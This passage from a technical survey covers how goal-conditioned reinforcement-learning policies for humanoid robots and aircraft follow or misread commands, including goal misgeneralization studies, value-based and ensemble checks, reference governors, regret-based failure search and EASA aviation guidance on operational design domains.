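Robotics researchers call this kind of policy a *behaviour foundation model*. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one in simulation and put it on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They used about 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, to keep its behaviour natural. The robot followed rewards for a chosen walking velocity, wrist height or pelvis height, none of which had been a training task. Adding two rewards produced combinations such as walking backwards with raised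 arms. The averaging formula makes this simple because, before any rescaling, the command for a sum of rewards is the sum of the commands for each.

The evidence from the real robot consists of selected demonstrations, without success rates. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable policy with an idealized one that had complete information and unvarying physics. The deployable policy scored 26 per cent lower on rewards, but only 2 per cent worse at copying movements and 11 per cent worse at reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop on rewards partly to rewards that are zero in most states. If one recorded state in a hundred earns a reward, a sample of 1,000 states contains only about ten that affect the command.

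Because of the sampling, the same reward can also produce different commands each time *z* is calculated. One reward for raising the arms produced several distinct behaviours in the robot, and another led to very poor scores in a few simulated runs. An operator should therefore test one *z* and save it, instead of recalculating it from the reward before each flight.

### Rewards outside the learned span

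B has a limited number of entries, 256 in the policy for the G1. The policy can exactly represent only rewards that are weighted sums of features derived from those entries. These rewards form its *span*. For any other reward, the formulas amount to a least-squares fit, so the policy pursues the closest reward within the span, and nothing in its input indicates that part of the original reward is missing.

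Suppose B distinguishes altitudes but not headings, and the recorded flights cover all headings equally at every altitude. An operator rewards the aeroplane for flying at 100 metres on heading 90. The fit keeps the altitude part of this reward and averages out the heading part, so the aeroplane flies competently at 100 metres, but in any direction.

The humanoid has a larger gap of this sort. The backward network that Li and colleagues trained receives only the robot's own state, such as its posture and velocity, so a reward that depends on a door or a cube lies outside the span. An aircraft policy built the same way could accept a reward for avoiding a village, which depends only on the aircraft's position, but not one for avoiding other traffic.

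A policy can sometimes perform a task even when the reward for it is missing. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) took BFM-Zero, whose training had included no interaction with objects, and, without changing the network, searched for commands that would make the simulated robot lift a shutter and pass beneath it. The search program proposes changes to the joint movements, calculates which changes in the command *z* would approximately cause them, and tries the results in the simulator. With the commands it found, the robot lifted the shutter, crossed on its feet and stood up. Searching over *z* directly never lifted the shutter, and adjusting the joints directly led the robot to crawl through on its torso. Across ten repetitions, the combined search completed more of each of three tasks than either simpler search. But it needs a simulator, a measurable description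 of each stage and time to search, so an operator can't use it to issue a new command mid-flight.

Two models from October 2026 give the networks more inputs. *I-BFM* (2026) adds the movement of objects and the state of contacts, so an operator can write rewards about both. *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy perceive the terrain, so the reward specifies what the robot should do and the policy adapts the movement to the ground. Each addition extends the span in one direction, and the developer still has to anticipate which parts of the world future rewards will depend on.

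### When the surroundings change too

A practised weighting can require unfamiliar behaviour if the surroundings change. Suppose a headwind delays the slow plan C more than the fast plan A, and A now takes 65 minutes and 3,250 kg of fuel while C takes 79 minutes and 2,900 kg. The cost index above which A is better than C falls from 50 to 25. At an index of 40, C is therefore better in calm air but A is better in the wind. A policy that has learned to fly slowly whenever the index is 40 will choose wrongly in the wind, even if it has practised that index and that wind separately.

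*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, ICLR 2025) presents a framework for this problem. It treats the surroundings as a *context*, such as a wind or a mass, that stays fixed during an episode and has its own Pareto front. If the policy can observe the context, the designer can add it to the state and treat the problem as an ordinary multi-objective one. If the context is hidden, the policy has to infer it from how the vehicle responds. The framework defines the goal as the best average score over all contexts at each weighting, so a policy may do well overall and still perform badly in a rare wind.

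To measure generalization, they train one policy or set of policies across many contexts and compare it with the best front known for each. They rescale the objectives separately in every context and compute

ratio = hypervolume of the generalist / hypervolume of the best front.

A ratio of 1 means the generalist matches the best front. If the generalist covers an area of 0.3 in a strong wind and specialists trained for that wind cover 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. Without the separate rescaling, a long trip in a headwind would count for more than a short one in calm air.

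The benchmark varies starting states and physical properties over several simulated tasks, and its evaluations took more than 1,700 days of computing. Leading multi-objective algorithms generalized poorly on it. A high ratio, like a high hypervolume, would not prove that a policy follows the weightings it is given, so a tester would need to repeat the rank correlations, or pairs of flights at two weightings, in each wind.

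Liao and colleagues tested their trained drone policy, without adjustment, under 15 combinations of radio conditions, workload and propulsion that differed from training. Its worst-case hypervolume fell by 4.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.6 per cent for the hand-designed rule whose flights it had imitated, so the policy had not learned all of the rule's tolerance for changed conditions.

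## Commands that are impossible or misread, and ways to catch them

An aeroplane that stalls at 12.8 metres per second can't hold a commanded speed of 12, however good its policy is. Other commands are within the aircraft's limits, but the policy can't follow them and flies badly. A policy can also fly well but do something the operator didn't ask for. These failures look different to an operator, and a check that catches one may miss another.

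### What the operator would see

An impossible command shows up as an error that never disappears. How the aircraft responds depends on the reward used in training. If the reward was 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, every flight towards an impossible goal received 0, so training did not favour any response over another. A reward based on distance from the goal favours getting as close as possible, which for a command of 12 metres per second means flying just above stall speed.

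Limits can also be impossible to meet together. In the earlier headwind example, none of plans A, B and C could meet both the time limit and the fuel limit. A weighting is never impossible in this sense, because even for an extreme weighting, a policy can stay at the end of the Pareto front.

Loss of competence means the policy fails at a command that another controller could have obeyed. It is usually obvious because the aircraft oscillates, circles without arriving or hits the ground. The racing drone's crashes at a thrust limit of 1.6 are an example.

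A misread command is the hardest failure to notice, because the aircraft appears to fly normally. Suppose a policy was trained to hold a commanded altitude above sea level, but only over flat land at sea level. Its inputs include a barometer and a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. The two instruments always agreed in training, so the policy could earn full reward by following either. If it learned to follow the radar, a command of 500 metres over a plateau 300 metres high will take the aircraft to 800 metres above sea level. It will hold that altitude smoothly, possibly in the path of other traffic.

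More practice over the same flat land would make the policy steadier without correcting its mistake. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a similar point about policies that plan ahead. Better predictions of each action's effects should reduce incompetent behaviour, but they can also help a policy with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

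### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. In the altitude example, the reward was correct on every practice flight. The failure in VVC-Gym was different because the scoring favored staying in the air and disregarding the command.

The founding experiments appeared in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who trained agents on Procgen, a set of video games that generate levels automatically to encourage robust generalization. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on more varied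 levels reduced the problem by helping agents distinguish the coin from its usual location.

Brown and Young studied whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. They then tested all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 runs per pair.

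The agents' choices were consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's object pairs predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

The agents were generally drawn more to shape than to colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Goals from the first stage still influenced the agents after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

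Brown and Young built a simple model of this process that assigns a value to each colour and shape. Each training stage raises the values of the goal's features, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster. They fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. The table shows how often the full model and three reduced versions correctly predicted the preferred object, again leaving out near ties.

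| Model | All runs | Only runs that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Ignoring effects of one feature on another | 84.2% | 75.3% |
| Using only the last stage | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Knowing about earlier stages therefore helped considerably, but knowing their order added little. These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model. When they held back a quarter of the training histories, the model's average error was only about 1 per cent higher. The study covers one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history.

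### When the goal is an input

The agents in these experiments received no commands. The same object earned the reward throughout each training stage, and an agent in a maze with only a red cross could not tell whether color or shape mattered. A goal-conditioned policy that always flew to the same place would fail most of its practice commands, so training discourages that form of the problem.

The policy still has to learn what the command refers to. In the altitude example, it responds correctly to every change in the commanded number but measures altitude from the wrong starting point. Testing only whether a higher command produces a higher flight would not reveal this error.

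A policy can also rely on the situation instead of the command when the situation predicts the command during training. If every practice flight that came low over the runway had a command to land, the policy could learn to land whenever it was there, and might do so even when the operator commands a climb. Drawing commands independently of the aircraft's situation prevents this, and practice over hills would correct the altitude policy. Both remedies require the developer to anticipate the confusion.

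### The policy's own value estimate

Many training methods produce a value function that software can check before accepting a command. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) proves that, with a reward of 1 on arrival and no discounting, the value of an optimal policy equals its probability of reaching the goal. *SUN* (2026), which presents a method for choosing novel goals to explore, proves that a goal no policy can reach has a true value of zero. In principle, an operator could therefore reject any command whose value is too low.

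Discounting makes a goal-conditioned value harder to interpret. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.13 could mean certain arrival after 200 steps or a 37 per cent chance of arrival after 100. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that researchers use these values both as distances in steps and as scaled probabilities of future states. A threshold suited to one use may make no sense for the other.

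*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) proposes a more direct test, in which a separate evaluator estimates the probability that this particular policy will reach the target within a set number of steps, and rejects targets that seem infeasible. An operator who needs the aeroplane on a new heading within 40 seconds can use that probability to judge whether the policy is likely to get there in time.

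Both kinds of estimate come from networks, which can be wrong about unfamiliar commands. Hindsight relabelling can make this worse because the substitute goals are states that the aircraft reached, so the training data may include few impossible goals. The graph-search planner's success in mazes suggests that value estimates can identify short, feasible legs, but it doesn't show how often they would detect an impossible command.

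The estimate may not reveal a misread command either. The altitude policy's value function was trained on the same flights over flat land, so it could predict a high return for a command of 500 metres while the aircraft is flying at 800.

### Disagreement among several networks

A developer can train several value networks from different random starting points and compare their estimates. The estimates should agree where training data is plentiful and are more likely to differ elsewhere. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the lowest value from such an ensemble, which corresponds to the longest estimated distance. If four networks estimate that a waypoint is 60 steps away and a fifth estimates 140, the method uses 140.

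Giving extra weight in training to the cases identified by disagreement raised GOAT's success on unfamiliar tasks by 4.5 percentage points, which is some evidence that those cases are useful. However, Yang and colleagues used disagreement to improve the policy, not to warn an operator, so the result doesn't show how often warnings based on disagreement would miss failures or raise false alarms.

Several networks can also give the same wrong answer. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape over colour to the type of network they used, so other networks of that type would probably share it. Similarly, five networks could all extend the trend in engine power they learned in training to speeds near the stall, where the trend reverses.

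### Distance from practised commands

The simplest check compares a new command with the training records and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. It needs no value function, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar. For example, a speed difference of one metre per second matters more near an aircraft's stall speed than in fast cruise.

A command's distance from practised ones gives some indication of whether it will fail. With the Bilinear Flow Policy, errors tended to be larger when the new goal differed from a practised one in unfamiliar ways. But commands close to practised ones can also fail, as Gong and colleagues' results near achievable goals and Dash's success maps showed.

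The comparison should include the aircraft's situation as well as the command. In the altitude example, 500 metres is a familiar command, so a check on that number alone would accept it. A check that also compared the two altimeter readings would detect a 300-metre difference that never occurred in training. Distance can therefore catch some misread commands if the comparison includes the relevant measurement.

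### Altering the command until it is feasible

A *reference governor* sits between the operator and the controller. As *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (2021) describes it, the governor monitors the commanded value and adjusts it so that the vehicle stays within its limits. A common version moves the command only part of the way from its last accepted value:

v_new = v_old + κ(r − v_old).

Here *r* is the operator's command, *v* is the command that reaches the policy, and κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted flight within limits.

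Suppose an aeroplane in level flight must never bank more than 55 degrees and overshoots every change in bank by 20 per cent. A command of 50 degrees would take it to 60. The governor sets κ to 0.91 and passes on 45.5 degrees, which produces a peak of 54.6. Once the aircraft has settled, the governor can pass on the remaining 4.5 degrees, and the new peak is only about 51.

A governor must also handle commands that the system can never hold. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) defines the admissible commands as those whose steady state and control inputs are both within limits. A commanded speed below stall speed is outside this set, so a governor for the aeroplane would lower the command only as far as the lowest speed in the set.

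Conventional governors need a model of the vehicle and its controller. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* describes one that instead learns from data and is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints throughout learning, and applies it to preventing fuel truck rollovers. *Robust and Safe Autonomous Navigation for Systems with Learned SE(3) Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) combines a governor with a learned model of the vehicle. The governor moves a reference point along the desired path only while a calculated safety margin stays positive.

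Other safety filters leave the command unchanged and alter the policy's actions, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021). The advantage of changing the command instead is that the network can receive a value it was trained on. With an action filter, a policy commanded to fly at 12 metres per second may keep producing actions that would slow it down, while the filter keeps intervening.

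A governor is only as reliable as its prediction of how the policy will respond. If the policy becomes unstable at an unusual command, a model based on ordinary flights may not predict the instability. A governor with limits on speed and bank would also pass the command of 500 metres over the plateau, because flying at 800 metres breaks neither limit. Since the aircraft may be following a different command from the operator's, the display should show both.

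### Searching for commands that cause failure

Before deployment, a search program can look for failures in simulation. It chooses a command and a starting situation, simulates the flight, and uses the result to look for a worse case. This can find failures that random tests miss because they occur only under narrow conditions, such as one particular heading and speed. The search works best when performance worsens gradually near the failure. If the failure is sudden, nearby results don't show where to search next.

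A search for large errors will keep finding impossible commands. A better score is *regret*, the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy under test. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an impossible command has zero regret, because even the best policy gets a return of 0. Nobody knows the best return for every command, but another controller's return can serve as a lower bound. In VVC-Gym, any command that the PID controller achieved and the learned policy missed would be a real failure.

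*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to choose training environments. Suppose only one practice flight in 1,000 crosses hills, and the altitude policy earns nothing on that flight. Its average return falls by 0.1 per cent, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret on the hilly flight is the full return it could have earned, so that flight is the most useful one to practise.

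The paper shows that goal misgeneralization can persist under training that approximately maximizes average return, but not under training that approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, training in randomly varied environments produced goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. Those methods searched over environments, so the results are only indirect evidence about searching over commands.

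This search is the most promising of these checks for finding misread commands, because it can compare what the aircraft did with what the operator meant. But the simulator has to include the conditions that make the two differ. If it has no hills, the search will never expose the altitude policy's mistake. A search that finds no failures also can't provide the statistical bound that random testing does, because it doesn't draw commands at random.

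### What European aviation guidance asks for

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning systems that assist people or work with them in safety-related aviation. The developer has to define an *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system should work, and a more detailed *operational design domain* for the part that contains the learned model. The design domain lists the operating parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another, and experts should review it.

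Developers must then show that their data are complete and representative for this domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the space of possible inputs into small boxes and count the data points in each. The domain is also the framework for monitoring data once the system is in use.

EASA (2026) restated these ideas in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The agency asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", and suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for. It says applicants should also explain how they will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and data changes after deployment.

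The guidance is still developing. The draft of Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that learn from data, including supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA had yet to respond to public comments on that proposal by 10 September, and a second proposal will apply it to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

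Developers also have to work out much of the method themselves. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and connect them to the network. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) offers one procedure and applies it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system. The procedure reduced the space to be verified by about 60 per cent, kept every safety-relevant combination and listed the regions that still lacked coverage.

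### Treating the command as part of the domain

Applying EASA's guidance to commands is an inference. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that the detailed domain defines the network's input space. A conditioned policy receives the command as an input, so the declared domain should include every commanded speed, heading, limit and weighting it may receive.

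Setting a separate range for each parameter would not exclude every impossible command. An aeroplane that stalls at 11 metres per second in level flight stalls at about 13 in a level turn banked at 45 degrees. A domain that allowed any speed above 12 metres per second and any bank up to 45 degrees would therefore include impossible commands. EASA asks developers to record this kind of dependence between parameters.

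Evidence of coverage should count each command together with the situations in which the policy practised it. The data would be complete if every relevant combination appeared, and representative if combinations appeared about as often as the declared domain specifies. If slow flight near the ground makes up 20 per cent of real commands but only 1 per cent of the test data, the data could be complete without being representative. After hindsight relabelling, the records should also distinguish goals the program commanded from goals it substituted later.

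Coverage shows where a policy has practised or flown tests but doesn't measure whether it obeyed there, so each box also needs a success rate or a measured error. These measures still would not reveal a variable missing from the domain. The altitude policy could succeed on all of its thousands of flights in every box even if the domain omitted terrain height.

In use, the monitoring software could check each command and situation against the declared domain before the policy receives them. It should then compare the result with the command, using a measurement independent of the policy. A barometer would reveal the 300-metre error over the plateau even if the policy's value estimate remained high. A weighting doesn't set a target that a single flight can be checked against, so the monitor would have to track time and fuel over many flights and compare them with that weighting's test results.
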